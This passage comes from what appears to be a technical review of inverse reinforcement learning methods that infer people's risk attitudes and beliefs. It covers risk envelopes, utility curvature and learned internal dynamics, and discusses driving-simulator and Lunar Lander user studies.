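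The sums do not help here because the observer cannot learn two of the four products they require. The feature for being too close is zero when the car ahead does not brake, and the other feature is zero when it does, so the products that multiply these zeros never affect the cost. The same thing happens on the ledge, where the cost of a fall matters only if the walker falls. The method is more likely to work when each feature matters under several disturbances.

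The split can also fail for a mathematical reason. In a table of genuine products, every row is a multiple of every other, but Singh and colleagues leave this requirement out because it would make the problem non-convex and hard to solve. They suggest checking that the corners of the remaining set give nearly the same weights, and that the table at each corner nearly meets the omitted requirement. The first check should catch the failure with the two drivers, since the free products would lead to very different weights. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations and three features, each of which varied under all three disturbances, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

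### Planning ahead and choosing imperfectly

For real driving, Singh and colleagues model a person who prepares for the next disturbance and reacts once it has happened. The algorithm above would require data on how the person would have reacted to disturbances that never happened, and the calculation becomes intractable with several future disturbances. They therefore switch to maximum likelihood. They fix the directions the envelope's sides face, then search for the side positions and cost weights that make the observed driving most probable. The probabilities come from soft-optimal choice, except that the model works backwards from the end of the plan and replaces the ordinary average at each stage with the worst average over the envelope. This is the step-by-step risk attitude covered by the proof in the previous section, so a sufficiently flexible reward function could fit the same driving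 under any envelope. With maximum likelihood, they also lose the convergence theorem and the guarantee that the estimate contains the true envelope.

### The driving game

Singh and colleagues tried this version on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car carried on as before, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres and their timing, but the researchers did not tell them the probabilities and described the leader only as an "erratic driver".

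After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to provide training data and another to test the predictions. The cost function had six hand-picked features, including the distance to the leader, the difference in speed and the smoothness of the driving. The envelope had an upper and a lower limit for each of the four probabilities. Singh and colleagues compared this model with a risk-neutral one that used the same features and averaged costs using the real probabilities.

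The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for all ten participants, with errors 2.6% to 22% lower (about 11% on average). These figures come from the test minute, so the improvement is not just a closer fit to the training data.

The 22% improvement was for a very careful driver who stayed about six car lengths behind on average. This driver's inferred envelope put the probability of braking between about 0.5 and 0.85, although the real figure was 0.3. At one point when the cars were close together, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model spread its predictions widely and included some that closed the gap further. The risk-neutral model did better on a few stretches, mostly when the cars were five or six lengths apart, which Singh and colleagues attributed to slight overfitting and too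 little training data.

Another participant stayed about three car lengths behind. This driver's envelope was narrow and showed no particular bias, and the two models predicted about equally well. This is expected of a risk-neutral driver, since the risk-neutral model is a special case of the other.

A third participant is harder to interpret. The envelope gave the leader's braking a very low probability and its acceleration a wide range of probabilities, and the risk-sensitive model improved predictions by 13–14%. Singh and colleagues say that this uncertainty about acceleration led the driver to brake early to keep a safe distance. But a driver who mainly fears that the leader will speed away has no obvious reason to brake, so the envelope may predict this person's driving well without describing what they feared.

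Singh and colleagues also argue that adjusting the cost weights alone is not enough. For the very careful driver, the two models had similar weights on most of the main features, yet their predictions differed a lot. The comparison shows that these six features, combined with the real probabilities, cannot account for the driver's caution, though a more flexible cost function might.

### Fear or false belief

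The 22% improvement is hard to interpret because the risk-neutral model used the real probabilities, which the participants did not know. Singh and colleagues never fitted a model of a risk-neutral driver with a mistaken belief about how often the leader brakes, so the improvement could come from allowing for risk aversion, a false belief, or both.

They do not claim to separate the two. They hold that a coherent risk measure covers both risk and ambiguity (uncertainty about the probabilities themselves) in a single model, and they cite Ellsberg's urn problem as evidence that people dislike ambiguity. They say the game may count as ambiguous because participants did not know the probabilities, or as risky because practice gave them an idea of the leader's habits. Combining the explanations does no harm if the observer only wants to predict what a driver will do next.

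Taken literally, the careful driver's envelope suggests a false belief. A risk-averse person who knows the odds and uses a measure such as CVaR has an envelope that contains the real probabilities, as walker B's does. This driver's envelope started at 0.5 for braking, so it left out the real probability of 0.3. Risk aversion alone would not lead anybody to pay more than 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if the leader brakes, since that is its average value, but somebody with this envelope would pay up to 0.5.

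However, the lower limit may be one of the least reliable parts of the estimate. As in the simple example, this limit has little effect on driving whenever braking is the worst thing that can happen. Maximum likelihood does not guarantee that the fitted envelope contains the true one, and the driver provided only a minute of training data.

The earlier game gives similar evidence. The leader in that game slowed down with a probability of only 2.5%. Majumdar and colleagues used the cutting method, which should never remove part of the true envelope. For one very careful participant, almost all the remaining distributions gave slowing down a high probability. If the participant had known the odds and merely been risk-averse, the real distribution should have remained too. This inference assumes exactly optimal choices and correct costs, and neither assumption is likely to hold for a person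 using a joystick.

One participant dropped back even further than the risk-sensitive model predicted, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a false belief may explain this. They note that participants had rarely seen the leader slow down during practice, so this one may have overestimated how much it slowed. The practice minute contained 30 manoeuvres, so the leader would slow down less than once on average. The envelope cannot directly represent a mistake about how much the leader slows, because such a mistake concerns the fixed rule, which the model assumes the driver knows. They propose adding an imaginary, slower speed to the list of disturbances.

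In the later game, everyone saw the same sequence of manoeuvres in the training and test minutes, so false beliefs are less likely to have come from some people seeing more braking than others. Participants may still have arrived with different expectations of an "erratic driver", or remembered the same minute differently.

Two further fits to the same data, which the researchers have published with their code, would help separate risk aversion from false belief. The first would restrict the envelope to a single distribution, fitted freely, to represent a risk-neutral driver with a possibly false belief. It would need only three numbers, because the fourth probability follows from the others. The second would force the envelope to contain the real probabilities, to represent a risk-averse driver who knows the odds. If the first fit predicted the test minute as well as the full model did,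 there would be no need to assume risk aversion, and if the second did, there would be no need to assume a false belief. Both might do well, since a minute of driving in which braking is nearly always the worst event contains little information about the difference.

New conditions in the experiment would be more informative. In the simple driving example, suppose the researchers give the driver a bonus worth 200 whenever the car ahead brakes. The bonus is the same at every distance, so a person who takes averages has no reason to move. But braking is now the better outcome, and a driver whose envelope runs from 0.2 to 0.6 will fear that the car ahead does *not* brake. This driver uses 0.2 in place of 0.6 and moves up to 2 metres. In a separate condition, the researchers tell the driver that the real chance is 30%. The distances would be:

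| Why the driver stays 6 m behind | Original task | With the bonus | Told the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives being too close 3.5 times the weight, knows the odds | 6 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Is risk-averse, knows the odds | 6 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| Is risk-neutral, believes the chance is 60% | 6 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| Is unsure of the odds and plans for the worst | 6 m | 2 m | 3 m |

The cutting algorithm would also detect the effect of the bonus. If the driver stays at 6 metres, the algorithm removes every v below 0.6, leaving only the belief of 60%. If the driver moves to 2 metres, it removes only values below 0.2. It would still classify the driver in the first row as mistaken, because it takes the costs as given. The test relies on people counting the bonus together with their other costs and believing what the researchers tell them, and some people may do neither.

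### Choosing what to watch

The bonus works because it creates a situation that ordinary driving would not provide. A learner can also look for informative situations automatically. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe that many demonstrations are redundant because they cut the envelope where earlier ones have already cut it. In a shared task, the robot's actions are often the main disturbance for the person, so the robot can choose actions that draw out more useful responses.

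The direction of a cut depends only on the cost of the person's action under each disturbance, so the robot can estimate it in advance. For each possible manoeuvre, the robot simulates random responses by the person, calculates the directions of the resulting cuts, and measures how far they differ from those of earlier successful cuts. It then picks a manoeuvre at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of this difference.

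Chen and colleagues tested the method on six randomly generated systems, with 30 runs of 100 steps for each. Prediction errors fell faster than with the original method and varied less from run to run. There is much less evidence from people. Because participants tend to change their driving style between sessions, Chen and colleagues analysed a single continuous drive instead of comparing sessions with and without the method. The leading car chose its manoeuvres at random, and they checked afterwards whether their method would have favoured the informative ones. The most informative moment came when a driver kept up speed while closing in on the leading car. The method would then have chosen acceleration with probability 0.42, a steady speed with 0.38 and braking with 0.20.

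Chen and colleagues call this driver risk-seeking and explain the behaviour by saying the driver thought braking was unlikely. That explanation fits a risk-neutral driver with a false belief equally well. With better queries, the observer can find the boundary of the envelope sooner, but still cannot tell from them whether it comes from risk attitude or belief.

Active queries could make the confusion worse. The method assumes that the envelope stays fixed, but the robot changes how often it makes each manoeuvre. A person who judges the odds by watching the robot would revise their beliefs, and the observer would then be combining cuts from different envelopes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt in this way and leave the problem to future work.

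A different approach is to tell the person the probabilities and vary them. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) described the identifiability of coherent risk measures in IRL as largely unresolved, and studied what a learner can find out by designing the environment. It noted that if every outcome costs either 0 or 100, everybody prefers the action with the smaller chance of costing 100, whatever their risk measure, so the answers contain no information about risk attitude. The questions need at least three levels of cost.

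Cheng and colleagues prove that, with three or more levels and under some technical conditions, for any two different combinations of cost function and risk measure in their class, some set of probabilities leads to different choices. For example, suppose walkers A and B each choose between a certain cost of 120 and a 50% chance of a fall. A puts the gamble's cost at 0.5 × 300 = 150, so A takes the certain cost. For B, the worst third of cases are now all falls, so the gamble costs only 100 and B accepts it. If the person's true combination is on a finite list of candidates, randomly designed questions eventually identify it. In simulations, questions that Cheng and colleagues designed to separate the leading candidates identified it much faster.

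They assume that the person always gives the best answer. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes, such as those a person makes when tired or nearly indifferent. They ask the person to make a series of choices between two options with stated probabilities. They base each question on the earlier answers and update the probability of each candidate risk measure. The list of candidates is again finite, because different risk measures can rank all the available options in the same way. Under their conditions, the remaining error shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of questions.

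One of their example questions offers two portfolios and lists each one's loss at every tenth percentile. If we interpolate between the listed points, portfolio A loses 1.33 on average and B loses 1.13, so a risk-neutral investor prefers B. In the worst 30% of cases, A loses 8.3 on average and B loses 9.2, so an investor with CVaR at α = 0.3 prefers A. In the worst 10%, A loses 11 on average and B loses 9.75, so an investor concerned only with those cases prefers B. Choosing A is therefore evidence against both risk neutrality and a concern with only the most extreme losses.

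Liu et al. and Cheng et al. both assume that the person accepts the stated probabilities, which rules out a false belief. Their methods can measure how someone treats known odds, but not what that person believes about a ledge. Walker C would answer the portfolio questions like a risk-neutral investor and still take the detour.

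## Inferring risk attitude as the curvature of a utility function

With a risk envelope, an observer explains a person's caution by changing the probabilities the person seems to use. The observer can instead keep the real probabilities and change how much each outcome is worth to the person. Methods that do this represent risk attitude as the shape of a *utility function* U, which converts the person's total reward into its worth to them.

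Lazzati and Metelli assume that the demonstrator picks the policy with the highest value of

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards from the H steps of a task. They require U to be continuous and to rise with the total. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total is at most H, and they fix the scale by setting U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. If U is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral. If the curve flattens as the total grows, a gain adds less worth than an equally large loss takes away, so the person avoids gambles. A curve that gets steeper describes somebody who seeks them.

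### Why earlier winnings matter

In Lazzati and Metelli's main example, a person chooses between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to take the 50 if they have nothing else, but to gamble if they have already collected 1,000 euros.

A square-root utility produces this pattern if the gamble pays out half the time. If the person starts with nothing, the sure 50 has a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½√150 ≈ 6.12, so the person takes the 50. If the person starts with 1,000 euros, the sure option has a utility of √1050 ≈ 32.40 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½√1150 + ½√1000 ≈ 32.77, so the person gambles.

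A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Here it rises from 37.50 euros to about 73.70, close to the average payout of 75. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) describes the usual measure of risk aversion, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −U″(x)/U′(x), which divides the bend of the utility curve at wealth x by its slope there. For the square root it is 1/(2x), so this person becomes less risk-averse as they get richer.

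Standard IRL assumes that a person's choice depends only on the current state, so it cannot describe somebody who faces the same two options twice and chooses differently because of earlier winnings. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves the related result that no ordinary reward function, which scores one step at a time, can express any of the standard risk-averse utilities. The intuition is that, for any ordinary reward, some policy that depends only on the current state maximises the average total.

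This is consistent with the earlier proof that some reward fits each pairing of belief and risk attitude, because that proof started from a policy that depends only on the current state. The proof also applies to the gambler once the observer includes the running total y in each state. If a step that earns r then gets a reward of U(y + r) − U(y), the rewards add up to U of the final total, and a risk-neutral person with these rewards makes the same choices. Past gains are therefore evidence of a risk attitude only if the observer assumes that the reward for a step does not depend on them.

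*Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) credits Bäuerle and Rieder with proving in 2014 that the best policy needs only the current state and the accumulated reward, plus the accumulated discount if later rewards count for less. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also shows that the state and the accumulated reward are enough. Lazzati and Metelli use this result to compute the best policy for a given utility function U. They add the accumulated reward to the state and give a single reward at the end, equal to U of the total. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task, so they round rewards to a grid.

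If the result of every action is certain, U has no effect on behaviour. Each plan leads to one known total, and because U always rises, the plan with the highest total also has the highest utility. An observer therefore learns nothing about a person's risk attitude from choices without risk, and a later section can use such choices as a test.

### Which utilities fit a choice

An observer with this model could try to learn U when the reward is known, learn the reward when U is known, or learn both. Lazzati and Metelli solve only the first problem and leave learning both to future work. An earlier thesis by Sandrelli (2020), *Reward Estimation of Risk Sensitive Agents via Gradient Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimates reward weights and the degree of risk aversion together, but only if the observer already knows which risk measure the person uses.

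Even with a known reward and known dynamics, many utilities can fit the same behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with two actions in a task of two steps:

| Total reward | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under action 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance under action 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The person chooses action 1. Since U(2) = 2, this choice is optimal whenever

0.4 U(1) + 0.5 U(1.5) + 0.2 ≥ 0.2 U(1) + 0.8 U(1.5)

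which simplifies to U(1.5) ≤ ⅔(1 + U(1)). Any rising curve that meets this condition is compatible with the choice. A straight line is not, because action 2 has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.35. In fact, the condition always puts U(1.5) below the midpoint of U(1) and U(2), so the person must be risk-seeking over this range, but the observer cannot tell how strongly.

We would have learned less if the person had taken action 2, the careful choice. The inequality would be reversed, and every risk-averse utility function would fit, as would the straight line and some mildly risk-seeking curves.

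Two utility functions can both fit a demonstrator's choices in one environment but predict different choices in another. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's proofs, the demonstrator prefers an action with equal chances of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to an action with equal chances of 0.25 and 0.75. With U(0) = 0, this only requires U(1) to be at least U(0.25) + U(0.75). Two utilities that meet this condition both set U(0.25) = 0.01 and U(1) = 1.99, but one sets U(0.75) = 0.02 and the other sets it to 0.99. Suppose the second action changes to a 30% chance of 1 and otherwise 0, which both utilities value at 0.597. The first action is worth 0.505 under the first utility and 0.7475 under the second, so the two utilities predict opposite choices. Another of the proofs changes the rewards instead of the dynamics, with the same result.

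The ambiguity can also mislead a machine that acts for the person in the original environment. Suppose the person takes a sure 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. Under one compatible utility function, both options have an expected utility of 0.1, so a machine that uses it is indifferent and may gamble. Under another, the sure option has a utility of 1.099 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.099. If the second function is the person's own, the machine's gamble lowers their expected utility by 1 on a scale that runs from 0 to 2.

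### Learning from several environments

An observer can narrow down the set of possible utility functions by watching the same person in several environments, since U must fit the person's behavior in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U is identifiable if the observer sees every optimal policy in every possible environment with at least three states, two actions and two steps.

The proof adapts the *standard gamble*, a common way of measuring utility. The observer offers a sure total or a gamble between a higher and a lower one, and varies the chance of the higher total until both options are optimal. For a task with two steps, the observer can use three such comparisons. The table gives the chance of the better outcome at which the two options are equally good, for a risk-neutral person and for somebody with U(x) = √(2x):

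| Sure total | Gamble | Risk-neutral | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 or 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 1 | 1.5 or 0.5 | 50% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 50% | 71% |

Each row gives one equation, and the three unknowns are U(0.5), U(1) and U(1.5). Solving the equations for the square-root person gives the correct value, U(1) = √2. The observer can't use a single gamble between 0 and 2, which would be simpler, because both outcomes of a gamble include the same reward for the first action and so can differ by at most 1. Once the observer knows U(1), one more comparison is enough to find U at any other total.

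The result depends on the person knowing the probabilities. A risk-neutral person who treats stated probabilities of 54%, 57% and 71% all as 50% would give exactly the answers in the last column of the table. The observer would find a single utility function that fits every answer and conclude that this person is risk-averse.

### Two algorithms

Real observers have a limited number of demonstrations and may have to estimate the dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli measure how badly a utility function fits by the difference between the highest achievable average utility and the demonstrator's average utility. If the utility function is correct and the data are perfect, the difference is zero.

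The CATY-UL algorithm tests a candidate utility. It estimates the dynamics from samples and plans the best policy for the candidate. It then calculates how far the demonstrator's expected utility falls below that policy's in each environment, and accepts the candidate if these differences add up to less than a chosen threshold. To test one candidate to within an error of ε, the number of demonstrations needed per environment grows roughly as N²H²/ε², where N is the number of environments and H is the horizon.

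TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility that fits. It starts with some curve, finds the best policy for it and compares the totals this policy earns with those the demonstrator earned. It then lowers the curve at totals the policy reaches more often than the demonstrator, and raises it at totals the demonstrator reaches more often. After each change, it switches to the nearest curve that never falls and is not too steep. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data and steps, the average of these curves very probably comes close to fitting.

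Both algorithms use samples of the real dynamics, and neither estimates what the demonstrator believes.

### Fifteen people and a five-step game

To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would play a game with four levels and five turns. Staying put pays 0, 30, 100 or 500 euros a turn, depending on the level. A riskier option pays twice as much but has a one-in-five chance of dropping the player a level. A third option pays nothing and has a one-in-three chance of raising the player a level. The participants knew all the payments and probabilities, and chose an option for each of 33 combinations of level, turn and money already collected.

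Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on the money. This supports the model's central idea, but the questions were hypothetical. No question appeared twice, so some of the differences could also be ordinary inconsistency. The count includes any dependence on money, not just greater willingness to gamble when richer.

Lazzati and Metelli then compared four utilities by how far each person's play fell short of the best possible, as a percentage of the best:

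| Utility | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 28% |
| Square root | 13% |
| Square | 45% |
| Measured separately for each person | 22% |

They conclude that the risk-averse square root describes the participants better than standard IRL does. However, much of this ranking could come from measuring shortfalls as percentages of the maximum utility. Suppose somebody earns 72% of the best possible total for certain, through a mistake unrelated to risk. Their shortfall is 28% with linear utility, but only 15% with square-root utility and 48% with squared utility. These figures are close to the reported averages, so the comparison is weak evidence that the participants were risk-averse.

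The separately measured utilities came from standard gambles, in which participants compared sure amounts of 10 to 2,000 euros with a chance of winning 5,000. If people used one utility everywhere, these curves should have predicted their play well. The measured curve reduced the shortfall from 56% to 2% for one participant but increased it from 58% to 76% for another. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply their attitude to single gambles consistently over a series of decisions. Two participants' play fitted all four utilities almost perfectly, which shows that real answers can be ambiguous. TRACTOR-UL likewise produced different curves for the same participant depending on its starting curve.

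### An earlier method based on surprises

Several years earlier, in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) also inferred curved value functions from behaviour. Some of their curves come from *prospect theory*, a descriptive model of choice under risk in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Separate exponents set the curvature for gains and for losses, and separate weights can make a loss count for more than an equal gain.

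Ratliff and Mazumdar apply the curve to surprises instead of to the total reward. A surprise is the difference between what an action brings, including the value of the next state, and what the person expected of it. The value of an action is the number at which the curved surprises average out to zero. For example, a walker at the fork who weights gains and losses equally, with an exponent of 0.5 for both, counts the ledge as a loss of about 0.01 and takes it. With an exponent of 1.5, the loss is about 4.5 and the walker takes the detour. Experiments on single decisions usually find exponents below 1, so a typical person in this model would not avoid a rare, large loss. To explain the detour, the observer would need an unusual curve or a very heavy weight on losses.

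The method assumes soft-optimal choice and fits the curve's parameters by gradient descent to maximize the probability of the observed actions. Its policies depend only on the current state, so it cannot represent a person who gambles once they have 1,000 euros.

Ratliff and Mazumdar first tried it on simulated agents in a grid world with rewarding and penalised squares, where 7% of moves did not go as intended. With 1,000 trajectories and the right type of curve, the learned policies differed from the true ones by at most 0.047 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also fitted different types of curve to an agent that was risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses. An exponential curve cannot have that shape, and its error was 0.054 instead of 0.015. It still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so an observer could predict the agent's route correctly but misdescribe its risk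 attitude.

The other example used real Uber prices and travel times from Washington, D.C., but the passengers were simulated. They decided whether to take a ride or wait for a lower price. The learned policies were again close to the true ones. The paper's text says that more risk-averse passengers ride more often, but a figure caption says the opposite, so the example doesn't make clear how caution affects the choice. Neither example tests the method on human decisions.

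### A careful person with money in hand

An observer who learns U from a known reward and the real dynamics will attribute all caution to risk attitude, just as standard IRL attributes it all to the reward. On the hillside, suppose a safe walk along the ledge is worth 100, the detour 98 and a fall 0. A walker who knows that the chance of a fall is 1% takes the detour only if U(98) is at least 99% of U(100). The ratio is 98% for a linear utility, just under 99% for a square root and 99.3% for a cube root, so of these only the cube root explains the detour. The observer could conclude that walker C has a cube-root utility, when C is risk-neutral and wrongly believes that the chance of a fall is 3%.

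Past gains can help here, because a fixed false belief gives no reason to choose differently after winning money. The table shows how much the 50–50 gamble on 150 euros is worth to six people. When they have nothing, all six choose a sure 50 euros over the gamble.

| Person | With nothing in hand | With 1,000 euros in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Has a square-root utility | 37.5 | 73.7 |
| Has an exponential utility, U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/50) | 32.2 | 32.2 |
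| Uses CVaR with α = 2/3 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Takes averages, believes the chance of winning is 30% | 45 | 45 |
| Takes averages, minds losing a gamble as much as losing 60 euros | 45 | 45 |
| Takes averages, revises a belief of 30% after winning | 45 | 65 |

If the person starts to gamble once they have 1,000 euros, the observer can rule out the fixed belief and the fixed dislike of losing. If the person keeps taking the 50, the observer cannot rule out risk aversion. With an exponential utility, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient is the same at every level of wealth. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz list translation invariance as a property of a broad class of measures that includes this one and CVaR. Money already in hand then makes no difference to somebody who assesses each new choice separately. (A person who applies CVaR once to the total for a whole task can still take past gains into account.)

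A person's choice may also change because of what they value. Somebody who needs 50 euros for a train home has good reason to take the sure 50, but no longer needs it after collecting 1,000. This person might judge a gamble by how good its outcomes are on average, and not dislike spread in itself. Orthodox decision theory likewise attributes risk aversion to extra money mattering less and less. Lazzati and Metelli's model gives this person the same U as somebody who does dislike spread.

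The last person in the table changes their choice for a different reason. They think the game is equally likely to be generous, with gambles that pay out half the time, or stingy, with gambles that pay out one time in ten, so they put their chance of winning at 30%. If they then win 1,000 euros on a gamble in the same game, the odds that it is generous rise to 5 to 1, and their estimated chance of winning the next gamble rises to about 43%. They now value that gamble at 65 euros and accept it, although they are risk-neutral throughout. Anyone who becomes more optimistic about their chances after good outcomes can produce the same pattern, whether or not the change is reasonable.

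The source of the money therefore matters. A gift of 1,000 euros provides no evidence about the odds, so it should change the choice of the person with the square-root utility but not the choice of the person who learns from winning. In Lazzati and Metelli's questionnaire, participants knew the probabilities and only imagined the money they had collected, so they had little reason to revise their beliefs.

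## Inferring the demonstrator's model of the environment when the goal is known

IRL usually fixes the person's beliefs and infers their reward from their actions. When the goal is clear, an observer can instead fix the reward, assume the person is risk-neutral, and infer their beliefs about the dynamics. For example, if a video game player keeps missing a clearly marked target, they probably want to reach it and are wrong about what the controls do.

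In the hillside example, suppose the observer knows that the walker counts a fall as 100 and the detour as 2, and that σ = 1. A walker who takes the detour on 73% of walks must count the ledge as 3. The observer therefore infers that the walker believes the chance of a fall is 3/100, or 3%, and this inference is correct for walker C.

Counting falls would have given the observer the real rate of 1%, not the 3% the demonstrator believed. Reddy and colleagues point out that standard methods for learning dynamics have the same limitation, because they need records of a state, an action and the state that followed. A mistaken person acts on the next state they expect, which may never occur. Their actions are evidence of what they expect only because they used those expectations to plan.

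### Fitting values and beliefs together

In a longer task, a belief about one step affects the value of many earlier ones. Reddy and colleagues developed *inverse soft Q-learning* for this case. The observer watches the same person perform several tasks, each with a known reward function Rᵢ. The algorithm fits separate values Qᵢ for each task, because an action that is good for one goal may be bad for another, but it fits a single internal dynamics model q for all the tasks, because a new goal does not change what the person thinks the controls do.

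The soft Bellman equation connects the two. If the values follow from the reward and the believed dynamics, this difference is zero for every state and action:

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ q(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + β Vᵢ(s′)]

The algorithm searches for the values and beliefs that minimise

−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the observed actions and is small when soft-optimal choice with the values Qᵢ makes those actions likely. The second runs over all tasks, states and actions, and penalises values that do not follow from the believed dynamics. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the algorithm could choose any values that fit the actions and would learn nothing about the demonstrator's beliefs.

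Suppose the algorithm starts by assuming that the demonstrator believes the hillside ledge carries a 1% chance of losing 100. That belief gives the ledge a value of −1, but the values that fit the walks are −3 for the ledge and −2 for the detour. The difference δ is −2, so the penalty is 2λ. The algorithm could remove the penalty by raising the ledge's value to −1, but it would then predict the detour on only 27 walks in 100. If it instead raises the believed chance to 3%, it removes the penalty and fits the walks as well as before.

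When there are too many states to list, Reddy and colleagues apply the penalty to a random sample of states and actions. They also restrict the internal model to one next state for each action, so the sum over next states has only one term. That restriction would not work for the hillside, because a deterministic model cannot represent a belief that falls happen 3% of the time.

### Why one task is not enough

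Even when the reward is known, many different beliefs could explain a player's behaviour. For example, if a player always steers towards the same landing site, an observer could infer that the player thinks every button leads straight there, so that no button press is ever a mistake. Reddy and colleagues warn that their algorithm may learn a model of this kind from a single task. A soft-optimal player with this belief would press buttons at random, because all of them would be equally good. The observer can improve the fit by assuming the player thinks the buttons they press most often are the most likely to lead to the site, but this inferred "belief" only restates the player's habits.

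The first remedy is to watch the player do several tasks. When the landing site moves from left to right, the player presses different buttons. A player who thought that every button led to the left-hand site would see no way to reach the right-hand one, so this belief cannot explain the new behaviour. Since the player uses the same internal model in every task, the observer has to find a belief that explains the behaviour in all of them.

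Several tasks may still not be enough if beliefs can take any form. Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 49 cells with four moves, where any cell could be the target. Each task provides 49 × 3 = 147 numbers, by the same count as in the section on why careful choices fit all three explanations. All 49 tasks together provide 7,203 numbers, but an unrestricted internal model has 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 unknown probabilities.

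The second remedy is a prior that keeps the beliefs close to the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues assume that whatever the person expects from an action is something that one of the available actions really does, or a mixture of such things:

q(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a)

Here p is the real dynamics, and f(b | s, a) is the weight the person gives to the real effect of action b when predicting what action a will do in state s. If a player presses "left" expecting to move down, then f(down | s, left) = 1. On the grid, this reduces the unknowns to 49 × 4 × 3 = 588, which is how many numbers four tasks provide.

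The simulated users on the grid were mistaken about what the buttons did. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the algorithm's predictions of the cell each user expected to reach became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The problem was much easier when a user had the same mistaken belief in every cell than when the mistakes varied from cell to cell. The prior improved accuracy in the first case but had mixed effects in the second. In another simulation, a user steered a moving point in the belief that there was no inertia, and the algorithm correctly inferred that belief.

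The prior suits people who confuse the controls, but not people who exaggerate a danger. On the hillside, the real chance of a fall is 1% on the ledge and zero on the detour, so no mixture of the two can give walker C's 3%. Suppose the loss of 2 depends on which path the walker ends up on. Then the only belief the prior allows that produces 73 detours in 100 is that the paths are swapped. The walker would expect the ledge path to lead to the detour, with a loss of 2, and the detour path to lead to the ledge, with an expected loss of 1. An observer with this prior would conclude that C has mixed up the two paths, when C has only overestimated the danger of the ledge.

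### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine tasks, each with the flags in a different place. The assumed reward included a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the landing site.

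After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each participant played 45 rounds without assistance and 45 with it. The researchers varied which came first to rule out ordinary improvement with practice. To infer participants' beliefs about the game's physics, they drew 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and searched for the mixture of settings that best explained the unassisted play. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters. When they then searched over speed alone, the best-fitting game was slower than the real one.

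A slower game has weaker forces and slower movement. Reddy and colleagues report that the players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. For example, suppose a craft is falling at 10 metres per second, gravity adds 1.6 metres per second every second, and the engine can take away 3. With the engine on, the craft slows by 1.4 metres per second every second, so the player has to start braking about 36 metres up. A player who thinks gravity adds only 1 will wait until 25 metres and hit the ground at about 5.5 metres per second.

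The program used the learned beliefs to correct the player's controls. Each time the player pressed a button, it predicted where the player expected the craft to go next, then carried out the action whose real effect came closest to that. This did not require information about where the player was trying to land.

Participants landed successfully significantly more often with assistance and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft's average speed fell by 30%. Participants also rated statements about the game from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

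| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't run out of time | 5.17 | 6.17 |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
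| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |

The differences for running out of time and for "my actions were carried out" were not statistically significant. The ratings fit a false belief quite well. Without assistance, people tended to agree that the game carried out their actions, but disagreed that it carried out their *intended* actions. They also understood the task, so confusion about the goal is unlikely to have caused their crashes.

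Slow reactions could produce much of the same evidence. Somebody who knows how fast the craft falls but responds too late will play as if the game were slower, and do better when a program slows the craft down. An assistant that reduced the craft's speed without using the learned beliefs would have been a useful comparison. The participants could probably move their fingers fast enough, since they switched actions 84 times a minute with assistance and 18 times without it, but they may still have needed more time to see what was happening.

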